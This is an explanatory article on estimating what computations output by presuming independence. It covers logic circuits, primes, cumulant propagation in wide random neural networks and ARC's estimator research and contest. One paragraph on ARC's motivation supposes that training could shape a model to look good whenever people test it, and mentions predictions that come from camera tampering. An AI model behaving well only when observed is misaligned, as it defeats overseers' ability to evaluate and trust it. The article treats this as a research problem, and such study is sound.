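# When Presuming Independence Gives Badly Wrong Estimates of Computations

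## What it means to estimate a computation by presuming independence

A computation turns inputs into outputs by a fixed series of steps, and it is often useful to know what it does on average. For example, an engineer may want to know the fraction of random inputs on which a logic circuit outputs 1, or the chance that a program does something rare and harmful. The usual method is sampling, also called the Monte Carlo method, which means running the computation on many random inputs and averaging the results. Another method is to read the computation's definition and work out what each step should produce. Tracking every dependence between the steps exactly usually takes far too much computation, so this method needs a rule for which dependences to ignore.

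The most common rule is to treat two parts of a computation as unrelated until someone points out a link between them. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu named this rule the presumption of independence in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety. Number theorists have reasoned this way about the primes since at least the 1930s. The rule works surprisingly often, but it gives badly wrong estimates for some computations.

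### Averages, independence and covariance

The *expectation* of a quantity X, written E[X], is its average over the possible inputs, weighted by how likely each input is. If X can only be 0 or 1, E[X] is the probability that X is 1, so estimating a probability is a special case of estimating an expectation.

Two quantities are *independent* if knowing one doesn't help you guess the other. For independent quantities, the average of the product is the product of the averages, or E[XY] = E[X]·E[Y]. The *covariance* of X and Y is the amount by which this equation fails, E[XY] − E[X]·E[Y]. Suppose X and Y are both fair coin tosses, scored 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the coins are separate, XY averages 1/4 and the covariance is zero. If Y is a copy of X, XY averages 1/2 and the covariance is 1/4. If Y is always the opposite of X, XY is always 0 and the covariance is −1/4. X and Y each have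 the same distribution in all three cases.

To presume independence is to treat an unknown covariance as zero. Doing this at every step gives the *default estimate* of the whole computation. Variables can be dependent as a group even when every pair is independent. For example, if a third bit records whether two fair coin tosses differ, any two of the three bits are independent, but together they determine the third. Numbers called cumulants extend covariance to these larger groups.

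### A circuit with three inputs

A Boolean circuit passes bits through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 when both its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is. If a gate's two inputs are independent and are 1 with probabilities p and q, then AND outputs 1 with probability pq, OR with probability 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q), and XOR with probability p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. The default estimate gives every input bit a probability of 1/2 of being 1 and applies these formulas gate by gate.

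The center's 2022 paper gives an example of a circuit that takes three random input bits and outputs the XOR of two AND gates. The following wiring of six gates reproduces it.

| Gate | Reads | Default estimate | True probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (OR) | z1, z2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| B (OR) | z2, z3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| S (XOR) | z1, z3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| P (AND) | A, S | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Q (AND) | B, S | 3/8 | 3/8 |
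| Output (XOR) | P, Q | 30/64 | 2/8 |

Presuming independence gives the exact probability of a 1 at each of the first five gates, but nearly double the true probability at the sixth. It gives the probability that the output is 1 as (3/8)(5/8) + (5/8)(3/8) = 30/64, or about 47%. The true probability is 25%, because only two of the eight possible inputs, (1,0,0) and (0,0,1), produce a 1.

The estimate is wrong because P and Q both read S. Whenever S is 0, both are 0, so they agree much more often than two unrelated gates would. They are both 1 on two of the eight inputs, a probability of 16/64, where independence predicts 9/64, so their covariance is 7/64. The probability that an XOR gate outputs 1 is the sum of the probabilities that each input is 1, minus twice the probability that both are. The entire error is therefore twice the covariance, or 14/64.

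Two gates can share an input without making the estimate wrong. Gates A and S both take z1 as an input, but presuming independence still gives the correct estimate for their AND because the covariance of A and S happens to be zero. A diagram of which parts share a source therefore shows where an estimate could be wrong, but we have to do the arithmetic to find out whether it is.

The same procedure applies to neural networks. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is one of the simplest kinds. It multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and repeats. A common choice of function, called ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate the average output of one particular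 network from its weights, without running it on any input, assuming that the inputs follow a bell curve. Every neuron in a layer takes its input from the same neurons in the layer before. The small circuit raised the question of whether two parts with a common source can be treated as independent only once, but here it arises for every pair of neurons in every layer.

### Chance and missed structure

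An estimate can be wrong for two different reasons, one of which is harmless. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the harmless kind, in which the quantity to estimate is the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102, and so on up to √120. Someone who has computed none of the twenty digits has no reason to favor any value from 0 to 9, so they estimate each digit as 4.5 and the sum as 90. If they then calculate that the first digit is 5, the estimate rises to 90.5. The second digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. Once they have calculated all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

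The default was off by 12. The sum of twenty random digits typically misses its average by about 13, so chance explains the error. A sensible user of the default would have allowed for an error of about that size.

A *heuristic estimator* is an algorithm that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of *arguments* about it, and returns a best guess. An argument is any piece of information that bears on the quantity, such as a calculation of one digit or advice about which correlation to track. It can be much weaker than a full calculation. For example, an argument that narrows a digit to 5, 6, 7 or 8 raises the guess for that digit from 4.5 to 6.5. Christiano and colleagues compare the estimator to a proof checker, which checks proofs but does not look for them. The estimator likewise uses only the arguments it is given, so the quality of its guess depends on what someone supplies.

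An example about prime numbers from the 2022 paper shows the harmful kind of error. A number near x is prime with probability about 1/ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we presume that whether x is prime has no bearing on whether x + 1 is prime, then both are prime with probability about 1/(ln x)². The sum of these probabilities over all x is infinite. If we also presume that different values of x are independent of each other, then with probability 1 there are infinitely many pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime. In fact, the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

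The default was wrong here because it left out *structure*, a feature that makes the parts of a problem depend on each other in a way that changes the answer. Bad luck cannot explain the error, since the default gave the true outcome a probability of zero. The default's margin for error doesn't allow for structure, because it is also calculated by presuming independence.

The same default works well when x + 1 is replaced with x + 2. Since x + 2 is odd whenever x is, accounting for parity doubles the estimate. Accounting for divisibility by 3 then reduces it by a quarter, and larger primes reduce it slightly more, leaving it about 30% above the default. Nothing in the default calculation distinguishes this case, which needs a 30% correction, from the x + 1 case, where the correct answer is close to zero.

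It is also not always obvious afterwards which kind of error has occurred. The 2022 paper applies the default to the equation a³ + b³ = c³ in positive whole numbers and estimates that there should be infinitely many solutions, but very sparse ones, with about three expected for a and b up to a million. A search over that range finds none. Chance alone would produce that result about one time in twenty, so it is suspicious but not conclusive. There are no solutions because of the equation's structure. Every large solution would have to arise from a smaller one by a fixed formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This argument lowers the probability of a solution from 1 to 0.

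### Why anyone relies on a fallible default

Presuming independence by default has a good record, even when experts have predicted otherwise. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions in positive whole numbers, while the default predicts infinitely many, thinly spread. Noam Elkies proved Euler wrong in 1988, and the smallest solution has d = 422,481.

Presuming independence can also give an estimate where we have no proof. Christiano and colleagues ask how many primes lie between e^N and e^N + 1000N when N is one billion. Roughly one number in a billion is prime at that size, and the interval holds a trillion numbers, so the natural estimate is 1000. A true count below 500 or above 2000 would be very surprising, but proving that the count lies in that range may require a brute-force check that no computer could finish.

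An estimate that is beyond proof today may be proved later, however. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. The code of the proof runs to 17 million lines, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The hypothesis implies an estimate that could already be reached in a paragraph by presuming independence. If each whole number scores +1 when it has an even number of prime factors and −1 when it has an odd number, the running total stays about as close to zero as a tally of coin tosses would.

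Even so, the Riemann hypothesis does not settle the question about primes near e^N. Mathematicians can use it to guarantee primes only in intervals about as long as the square root of the numbers concerned, and here that length would have more than 200 million digits. Chip.pl's *Człowiek ustanowił rekord, a komputer przebił go w kilka dni* (2026) reported that, as of September 2026, nobody had proved that infinitely many primes come in pairs x and x + 2. Within a few weeks that year, mathematicians and AI systems had lowered the smallest number proved to bound the gap between infinitely many pairs of primes from 246 to 186, but the conjecture requires a bound of 2.

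Sampling is the other obvious alternative, and it is better for most everyday purposes. However, it is impractical for very rare events, since distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² would take about 2²⁵⁶ runs. It also doesn't explain the answer. If someone scrambled a circuit until it was unreadable, without changing what it computes, sampling would give the same estimate as before. A default estimate consists of steps that a reader can inspect, and when it is wrong, the error can be traced to a particular step where two things were less independent than presumed.

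The Alignment Research Center cares most about the second advantage. AI alignment motivated the 2022 paper, although the paper is not explicitly about it, as Jenner (2022) observed in *ARC paper*, an outsider's summary. A model might predict that a camera will show a smiling person either because it predicts that someone in the room will be smiling or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera, so the same prediction can come from different mechanisms. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of the center's researchers, describes the hope of estimating how often a model would fail catastrophically without first observing such a failure. The working rule is never to assume that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior, because training may have shaped a model to look good whenever people test it, in which case good behavior on samples is weak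 evidence about its behavior elsewhere.

### What the estimator is supposed to do

The presumption of independence is meant to be a default that changes when, and only when, someone points out a relevant link. To see when it should change, suppose an argument shows that a circuit outputs 1 exactly when k apparently unrelated bits, each as likely to be 0 as 1, are all 1. The estimated probability that the circuit outputs 1 should then be about 2⁻ᵏ. If a further argument shows that two of those bits are almost always equal, the estimate should double, because when one of the two is 1, the other almost always is too.

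It is harder to make sure that an estimate changes only when it should. If an estimator accepted any true property of the primes as an argument and then treated the primes as a random set with that property, someone could lead it to any conclusion by choosing the right property. A good estimator has to discard its estimate for x and x + 1 in response to the remark about even numbers, but keep its estimate for x and x + 2 when given a list of true but carefully selected facts.

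Christiano and colleagues list several properties that would help define the estimator. Its estimate of a constant should be that constant, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates of the terms. If an argument contains a proof that a quantity is at least zero, the estimate of that quantity should not be negative. The estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors, since any change it could predict should already be included in its current estimate. For example, before anyone computes the sixth digit of √101, its best guess of its later estimate should be 90, the same as its current estimate.

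The list deliberately doesn't require each new argument to improve the estimate. In the digit example, the first calculation was correct, but it moved the estimate from 90 to 90.5, further from the true value of 78. Valid arguments sometimes make an estimate worse by chance, and someone who wants to mislead can choose ones that do.

The 2022 paper reports no known estimator with all the properties it requires. The personal account from the Alignment Research Center acknowledges that an estimate built on presumed independence could be terrible. It claims that whenever such an estimate fails, some argument would repair it, but this claim is unproved.

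## Making the default estimate and knowing where it is accurate

Default estimates differ in how much information they carry from one step of a computation to the next. For the circuit in the previous section, we carried one number per gate, its probability of being 1. We can also carry the covariance of every pair of quantities, or cumulants for larger groups. This usually makes the estimate more accurate, but it takes more computation.

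### Means, covariances and cumulants

The simplest default estimate uses only means (averages). It adds them for a sum, which is always correct, and multiplies them for a product, as in the previous section.

Let z be a standard normal variable, a number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. (Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads, and it equals the quantity's covariance with itself.) If we track only means, we estimate the mean of z² as 0 × 0 = 0. The true mean is 1. The estimate is wrong because it treats the two factors of z² as independent when they are the same number.

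The same thing can happen when the factors differ. For example, if z1 and z2 are independent standard normal variables, the factors of (z1 + z2)(1 + z2) have means 0 and 1, so the estimate is 0. The product expands to z1 + z2 + z1z2 + z2². The first three terms have mean 0 and the last has mean 1, so the true mean is 1.

The next level of default carries covariances as well, and estimates the mean of a product as E[X]·E[Y] + Cov(X, Y). This gives 1 in both examples, which is correct. But now the covariances need update rules of their own. For a sum, the rule is exact: Cov(X + Y, W) = Cov(X, W) + Cov(Y, W). For a product, the usual rule is

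Cov(XY, W) ≈ E[X]·Cov(Y, W) + E[Y]·Cov(X, W).

The exact formula has one more term on the right, the third cumulant of X, Y and W, written κ(X, Y, W). It is the part of the mean of XYW that remains after we subtract everything that means and covariances account for:

κ(X, Y, W) = E[XYW] − E[X]·Cov(Y, W) − E[Y]·Cov(X, W) − E[W]·Cov(X, Y) − E[X]·E[Y]·E[W].

Higher cumulants follow the same pattern. To get the mean of a product of several variables, we list every way of dividing the variables into groups, multiply the cumulants of the groups in each division, and add up the results. The cumulant of a single variable is its mean, and the cumulant of a pair is its covariance.

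The previous section described two coin tosses and a third bit that records whether they differ. If we score each of the three as +1 or −1, every mean and covariance is 0, but the product of all three is always −1. Their third cumulant is therefore −1, and an estimate that uses only means and covariances misses the relationship completely.

Cumulant propagation, the most general version of the default, tracks all cumulants up to some order K and sets the rest to zero. The table compares the first three levels. The computation in its last row squares z and then squares the result.

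| Quantity | True mean | Means only (K = 1) | With covariances (K = 2) | With third cumulants (K = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z² | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (z1 + z2)(1 + z2) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z² × z² | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

With K = 2, the estimate for the mean of z² is right, but the estimate for its variance is 0 when the true variance is 2. This happens because the product rule for covariances multiplies every term by the mean of z, which is 0. The missing 2 is the third cumulant of z, z and z².

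The computation required grows quickly as K increases. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 means, a million entries in its covariance table, and a billion in its table of third cumulants.

### What it means to set a cumulant to zero

When we set every cumulant above order K to zero, we assume that any dependence in a large group of variables comes from dependences within groups of at most K variables. With K = 1, this is the original presumption of independence. With K = 2, we treat the variables as jointly Gaussian, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. The third and higher cumulants of a Gaussian distribution are zero, so these cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian.

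This describes a logic gate poorly, since the gate's output can only be 0 or 1, but it is much better for a neuron in a wide network with random weights. The neuron's input is a sum of many terms, each multiplied by a small random weight. No single term dominates, and a sum of many small, weakly related terms closely follows a bell curve.

The random weights also keep the neurons from depending strongly on each other. Any two neurons in a layer receive inputs from the same neurons in the previous layer, but with different weights whose signs agree about half the time, so most of the shared influence cancels. According to Wu and colleagues, the typical covariance between the inputs of two neurons is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of neurons in a layer, so quadrupling the width halves the covariance.

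### Carrying cumulants through a network

A multilayer perceptron alternates two kinds of step, and the default estimate is exact for one of them, multiplying a layer's inputs by a matrix W. The list of means μ becomes Wμ and the table of covariances Σ becomes WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Higher cumulants transform in a similar way.

The approximation enters at the nonlinear step. To estimate the mean output of a ReLU, we replace its input with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance and average the ReLU's output over that Gaussian. If the input has mean 0 and variance 1, this gives about 0.40, whereas applying the ReLU to the mean alone gives 0. This is why even the K = 1 version in Wu and colleagues also tracks the average variance of the neurons in the layer.

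For the covariance of two outputs, the algorithm uses a *Hermite expansion*, which writes the nonlinear function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under a bell curve. This turns the covariance of the outputs into a series in powers of C, the covariance of the inputs:

Cov(outputs) = a₁b₁C + a₂b₂C²/2 + a₃b₃C³/6 + …

The coefficients a and b depend only on the function and on the mean and variance of each input. For two ReLUs whose inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1, the first term is 0.025 and the second is about 0.0008, so keeping only the first term gives an error of about 3%. Wider networks have smaller covariances, which makes the error smaller. The shortcut fails for a neuron paired with itself, so the algorithm computes each neuron's variance separately.

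For larger K, a longer formula of the same kind gives the third and fourth cumulants of the outputs. The algorithm repeats the two steps at each layer, and the means at the last layer are its estimate.

### How the estimate compares with sampling

Wu and colleagues studied networks with n inputs, n outputs and n neurons in each hidden layer. They drew every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and drew the inputs independently from a standard normal distribution. They measured the squared error of the estimated means, averaged over many random choices of the weights.

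To reach a squared error of about ε², sampling needs about 1/ε² runs. Each run takes about n² operations, so the total is about n²/ε². They proved that cumulant propagation can match this, and that an improved version needs only about n/ε², which is n times less. The improved version stores the highest-order cumulants in a factored form, which removes a factor of n from the work without changing the answer. The theorem has several conditions:

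- The number of layers stays fixed while the width grows.
- The nonlinear functions are polynomials. ReLU is not a polynomial, but the authors expect that the proof can be extended to it.
- For the n-fold saving, the target squared error must shrink at least as fast as 1/n², though no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

Under the last condition, the theorem guarantees the n-fold saving only for estimates accurate enough that sampling would need on the order of n² runs (n² is about 65,000 at width 256). The guarantee also applies only in the limit of large width, so it doesn't specify how wide a network must be before the method outperforms sampling.

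They tested this with ReLU networks of up to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers, with K from 1 to 4. For the true answers, they ran each network on about 17 billion random inputs. With a single hidden layer the method is exact, because a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs is Gaussian. At width 256, the comparison with sampling depended heavily on the number of hidden layers:

| Hidden layers | Squared error of the best versions, for the same amount of computation |
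|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times lower than sampling |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times lower |
| 8 | Higher than sampling once K reaches 4 |

With 4 hidden layers, the advantage held across computing budgets spanning a factor of ten million. The squared error fell roughly in proportion to 1/nᴷ as the width grew, as the theory predicts. Two other nonlinear functions, GELU and tanh, gave similar results. But the method performed poorly in narrow networks, where a higher K sometimes made the estimate worse.

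These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer than sampling on real hardware, because nobody has seriously optimized the code.

### Counting problems with random parts

Similar methods work on some problems that have nothing to do with neural networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* considers quantities that are the average of a long product, where each factor depends on a random ingredient and on a shared input x. Three well-known problems have this form:

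- **Half-spaces.** Cut space in half with k random planes through the origin and keep one side of each. What fraction of all directions lies on the chosen side of every plane?
- **3-SAT.** A clause such as "a or b or not c" is false for one in eight settings of its three variables. Given k random clauses, what fraction of all settings makes every clause true?
- **Permanents.** Take a square table of random 0s and 1s, and choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column. How often are all the chosen entries 1?

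Presuming independence quickly gives (1/2)ᵏ for half-spaces and (7/8)ᵏ for 3-SAT. These answers ignore that all the factors depend on the same x. Suppose two 3-SAT clauses share one variable. Presuming independence gives a probability of 49/64 that both are true. If the variable appears the same way in both clauses, the true probability is 50/64. If one clause contains the variable and the other its negation, the true probability is 48/64, because the two clauses can never both be false. In a random formula the two cases are equally likely, so the errors tend to cancel. They do not cancel exactly in any particular formula, so a better estimate has to account for the remaining error.

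The center's method multiplies in the factors one at a time. An exact description of the partial product would soon become too large, so the algorithm simplifies it after each multiplication. Before multiplying in the remaining factors, it uses the way they were drawn to work out which parts of the description are likely to matter later. It keeps those and drops the rest, and the most important part it drops determines how large the error can be. Similarly, cumulant propagation computes one step and then discards the terms that contribute least for the computation they require.

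The Alignment Research Center reports that the method matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for half-spaces and 3-SAT. It still does worse than sampling for permanents. The method also relies on symmetry in how the factors are drawn, because the algorithm must find the important parts quickly.

The center had hoped to show that some estimate of this kind always beats sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported mixed results in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (December 4, 2026). They measure an estimator by adding up its squared errors as its budget grows. The squared error of sampling after N runs is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so an estimator with a finite total does strictly better. They found such estimators for several problems, including a version of 3-SAT with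 k variables per clause and the value of a network of random tensors (multidimensional tables of numbers) multiplied together.

However, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it. Strictly speaking, the counterexample applies only to a version of the conjecture that counts how often an algorithm looks up random data, but Hilton and colleagues conclude that the version about ordinary computation is very likely false too. The counterexample does not refute the center's weaker conjecture that some mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling.

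### A public contest

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center invited the public to improve on its algorithms for random networks, in a contest hosted by the platform AIcrowd. Contestants submit a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the mean output of each neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd ranks the programs by their squared error multiplied by the fraction of the allowed compute they use. This fraction has a minimum value, so reducing compute below it doesn't improve a program's score. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but the center predicted in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

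The first main round did not support this. The organizers kept the width of the warm-up networks at 256 but raised the depth from 8 layers to 32, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in that round tended to be variations of sampling.

Many of the strong entries replaced random inputs with a fixed set of inputs spread very evenly in all directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one that scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. Cumulant methods also improved, but not enough to match evenly spread inputs. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a survey of the entries, describes a cumulant method that carried a compressed version of the fourth cumulants.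 Its squared error was 77% lower than that of the K = 3 algorithm from Wu and colleagues, but still nearly eight times that of evenly spread inputs.

For the second round, the organizers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, in order to make cumulant methods more competitive. This cut the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64, the same ratio as 4 layers at width 256. Cumulant methods now did far better. By September, a contestant ranked about tenth had a score some 200 times better than sampling achieved on the same networks. The contestant, 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, directed Anthropic's model Claude to write the code and published measurements of what each part contributed:

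| What the estimate carried | Squared error in the last layer |
|---|---|
| Means and covariances | 3.93 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Third cumulants as well | 4.46 × 10⁻⁸ |
| An approximation to the fourth cumulants as well | 2.26 × 10⁻⁸ |

Adding third cumulants reduced the error about 88-fold, so most of the simpler estimate's error came from treating the neurons as jointly Gaussian. Most of the improvement came from third cumulants between different neurons. When 504aldo ignored these and corrected only the shape of each neuron's own distribution, the error stayed at 4 to 5 × 10⁻⁶, no better than with covariances alone.

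Third cumulants created in early layers also continued to matter. Each nonlinear step adds new ones, which later layers transform, and leaving out even one layer's contribution made the error about four times as large. Carrying all of them with the published algorithm would have used 3.7 times the permitted budget, so much of the work went into compressing the older ones.

### Conditions for an accurate default

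The neural networks on which these estimates beat sampling had random weights, many neurons per layer, few layers relative to their width, and inputs drawn from a known distribution.

Random weights make it safe to ignore most of the higher cumulants. In a trained network, some higher cumulants can become much more important, and an algorithm that always keeps only the lowest orders leaves them out. The Alignment Research Center suspects that the algorithm will need extra advice about which ones to track, updated at each step of training. Wu and colleagues saw a possible sign of this problem when they used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. The training worked, but slightly less efficiently than the ordinary method. They suggest this may be because their guarantees apply to random networks and not to partly trained ones.

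Even for random weights, the theorem limits only the average error over all networks of a given size, so the estimate could still be badly wrong for a few of them. Weights drawn at random are unlikely to give one of these networks, but someone who chooses the weights can pick one deliberately.

Greater width makes the default estimate more accurate because it brings the distribution of each neuron's input closer to a bell curve and weakens the dependence between any two neurons, but errors can build up with each additional layer. It is not known whether any mechanistic estimate can match sampling on random networks as the number of layers grows without limit, or at a fixed width as the required error keeps shrinking.

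Finally, the calculation has to start from the cumulants of the inputs. For standard normal inputs, every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0. We have no such formula for photographs or text, only a collection of examples. Wu and colleagues list such inputs as a key challenge for future work.

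## Checking the estimate against samples

For wide random networks, a theorem bounds the average error of the estimate. Most computations have no such theorem, so the practical way to judge a default estimate is to run the computation on random inputs and compare the results with it. A few hundred runs are often enough to show that an estimate is bad, though not why.

### The test

We write down the default estimate before looking at any outputs, so that we don't adjust it to match them. Then we draw N inputs at random, run the computation on each, and average the outputs. This sample mean differs from the true mean by chance, typically by about the *standard error*, which is the standard deviation of the outputs (the square root of their variance) divided by √N. If every output is 0 or 1 and the sample mean is p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N).

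The last step is to divide the gap between the estimate and the sample mean by the standard error. Chance alone makes this ratio exceed two about one time in twenty, and exceed five less than one time in a million.

The default estimate for the three-input circuit was 0.469, and the true value is 0.25. With 100 samples the standard error is 0.043, so the gap is about five standard errors. A more cautious test calculates the standard error as if the default were correct, which gives 0.050. The gap is then 4.4 standard errors, still far too large to be chance.

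Smaller gaps take many more samples, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of N.

| Default estimate | True average | Samples for a gap of 2 standard errors | Samples for a gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.469 | 0.25 | 16 | 63 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.500 | 0.499 | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |

The last column matters because the sample mean varies. If we flag an estimate when the sample mean differs from it by at least two standard errors, we detect a true gap of two standard errors about half the time and a true gap of four about 98% of the time.

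Wu and colleagues divide the squared error of an estimate by the variance of a single run. These sample sizes are then easy to find, because sampling with N runs has an error of exactly 1/N. The circuit's default estimate has an error of 0.26, so four random runs would do about as well. The paper's reference answers, from about 17 billion runs per network, have an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹¹, so comparing an estimate with them cannot measure an error much smaller than that.

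Testing many quantities at once requires a stricter threshold. In a network with 256 outputs, about a dozen sample averages would differ from their estimates by more than two standard errors by chance, even if every estimate were perfect.

### What a gap shows

The formulas for logic gates are exact whenever a gate's two inputs are independent. If the default estimate for a circuit is wrong, at least one gate must have dependent inputs. The gap between the estimate and the samples doesn't show which gates have dependent inputs or why.

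*ARC progress update*, Eric's 2025 post about the Alignment Research Center's work, describes a circuit whose outputs are 1s about 49% of the time, while the default estimate is 50%. Suppose the circuit has 100 input bits. If its outputs were like 2¹⁰⁰ separate coin tosses, the true fraction of 1s would typically differ from one half by about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a gap of one percentage point must have a cause.

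One possible cause is that several gates reuse the same inputs. Another is that only the first ten bits affect the output. There would then be only 1,024 distinct cases, and the fraction of heads in 1,024 coin tosses typically differs from one half by 1.6 percentage points, so 49% would be unremarkable. In that case the default estimate didn't account for 90 of the bits being irrelevant, and the rest of the discrepancy is due to chance. To correct the estimate, we would have to evaluate the 1,024 cases. Ten thousand samples of the output would look the same under either explanation.

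We can narrow down the source of the error by recording the value of every gate on each run. In the three-input circuit, the first five gates would pass the test and the sixth would fail, so the error must come from a relationship between the two gates that feed the sixth. We would still have to look at the wiring to see that both take input from the same XOR gate.

### Why a mechanistic estimator should not adopt the sample mean

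When samples contradict the default estimate, the sample mean is the better guess, and anyone who needs only a number should use it. The Alignment Research Center's 2022 paper acknowledges this. If pairs of primes x and x + 2 stopped turning up where the default predicts them, it would be foolish to keep expecting them. But the sample mean doesn't follow from the computation's definition, as a mechanistic estimate is supposed to.

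In Eric's example, a simple argument gives an estimate of the average output, and the estimator then runs the computation on a hundred inputs. Suppose the argument gives 1/2 and all hundred outputs are 1. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should correct its guess only for the hundred inputs it has checked. If the inputs are 100 bits long, this raises the estimate from 0.5 by about 4 × 10⁻²⁹.

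That response separates two uses of the same data. The hundred outputs are terms in the average, so correcting their estimated values changes the estimated average by a tiny, definite amount. The center calls this step *deductive*. The outputs are also evidence about the unchecked inputs, and using them that way is *inductive*. The inductive step has a much larger effect, but it depends on how the inputs were chosen. If someone picked the hundred inputs because they give a 1, the sample mean is useless as an estimate, but the deductive correction is still right.

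A program that tests a fixed, random-looking list of inputs is deterministic, but it still infers the behavior of the untested inputs from the tested ones, so randomness is not what distinguishes sampling from deduction. Some deductions are also uninformative. Someone could prove that a circuit always outputs 1 by trying all 2ⁿ inputs, but the proof would replace one apparent coincidence with 2ⁿ of them. As a rough measure, the center suggests that a good explanation should make the result much less surprising without being very long.

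The practical reason to look for the missed link is that it corrects more than one estimate. Suppose we replace the circuit's estimate of 0.469 with a sample mean of 0.25, and then want the probability that at least one of the final gate's two inputs is 1. The default estimate is 39/64, and the sample mean doesn't help us correct it. If we instead find the covariance of the two inputs, 7/64, we can correct the original estimate and also lower this one by 7/64 to 32/64, which is exact.

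### Repeated edges in a graph

The center's 2022 paper works through an error whose cause became clear from the kind of problem where it occurred. A directed graph is a set of points (vertices) joined by arrows (edges), and in this problem each edge has a numerical weight. A *Hamiltonian cycle* passes through every vertex once and returns to its start, and its weight is the product of the weights of its edges. The task is to estimate the total weight of all such cycles. Even deciding whether any Hamiltonian cycle has a nonzero weight is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large graph.

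With n vertices there are (n − 1)! possible cycles, if we count missing edges as edges of weight 0. The naive estimate gives each cycle a weight of Wⁿ, where W is the average weight of all the edges. A better estimate uses the fact that a cycle leaves each vertex exactly once. It finds the average weight of the edges leaving each vertex and replaces Wⁿ with the product of these averages. A third estimate does the same with the edges entering each vertex.

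The second and third estimates can differ widely, so the center combined them by presuming that the two corrections are independent and applying both. The combined estimate was better than either alone for many kinds of random graph. But it was much worse than even the naive estimate when the weights were heavy-tailed, meaning that a few edges were far heavier than the rest.

A small example with ten vertices shows how the error arises. Every edge has weight 1 except one, which has weight 91, so the average edge weight is 2.

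| Estimate | Average weight of a cycle |
|---|---|
| Naive | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |
| Outgoing edges | 11 |
| Incoming edges | 11 |
| Both corrections, presumed independent | 11 × 11 / 1,024 ≈ 0.12 |
| Both corrections, allowing for repeats | 11 |
| True value | 11 |

The true value is 11 because one cycle in nine uses the heavy edge. The naive estimate is the average product of ten edges drawn independently. Some draws include the heavy edge at least twice, which gives a product of at least 91², larger than any cycle's. The outgoing correction removes these repeats because it takes only one edge from each vertex, and the incoming correction removes them too. Applying both therefore subtracts the same repeats twice, making the estimate about 93 times too low.

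The center's analysis imagines drawing n edges with probability proportional to their weights. Let OUT be the event that exactly one of the edges leaves each vertex, and IN the event that exactly one enters each vertex. The combined estimate presumes that these two events are independent. But if the draw includes any edge twice, neither event can happen, so they happen together more often than independence predicts. With heavy-tailed weights, repeats are very common. The solution is to presume independence only among draws without repeats, which gives

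P(IN and OUT) ≈ P(IN)·P(OUT) / P(no repeats).

In the example, the heavy edge makes a draw without repeats about 93 times less likely than it would be with equal weights. Dividing the estimate by this factor brings it back to 11. For most graphs the probability of no repeats is hard to compute, so the center estimates it by presuming independence again, now between different edges. That presumption is also slightly wrong, but the revised estimate was typically much better than the outgoing or incoming estimate alone.

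### Repeated neurons in a network

A similar problem arises in neural networks when the same neuron appears twice in a cumulant. Wu and colleagues identified it in theory and then ran an experiment to confirm it.

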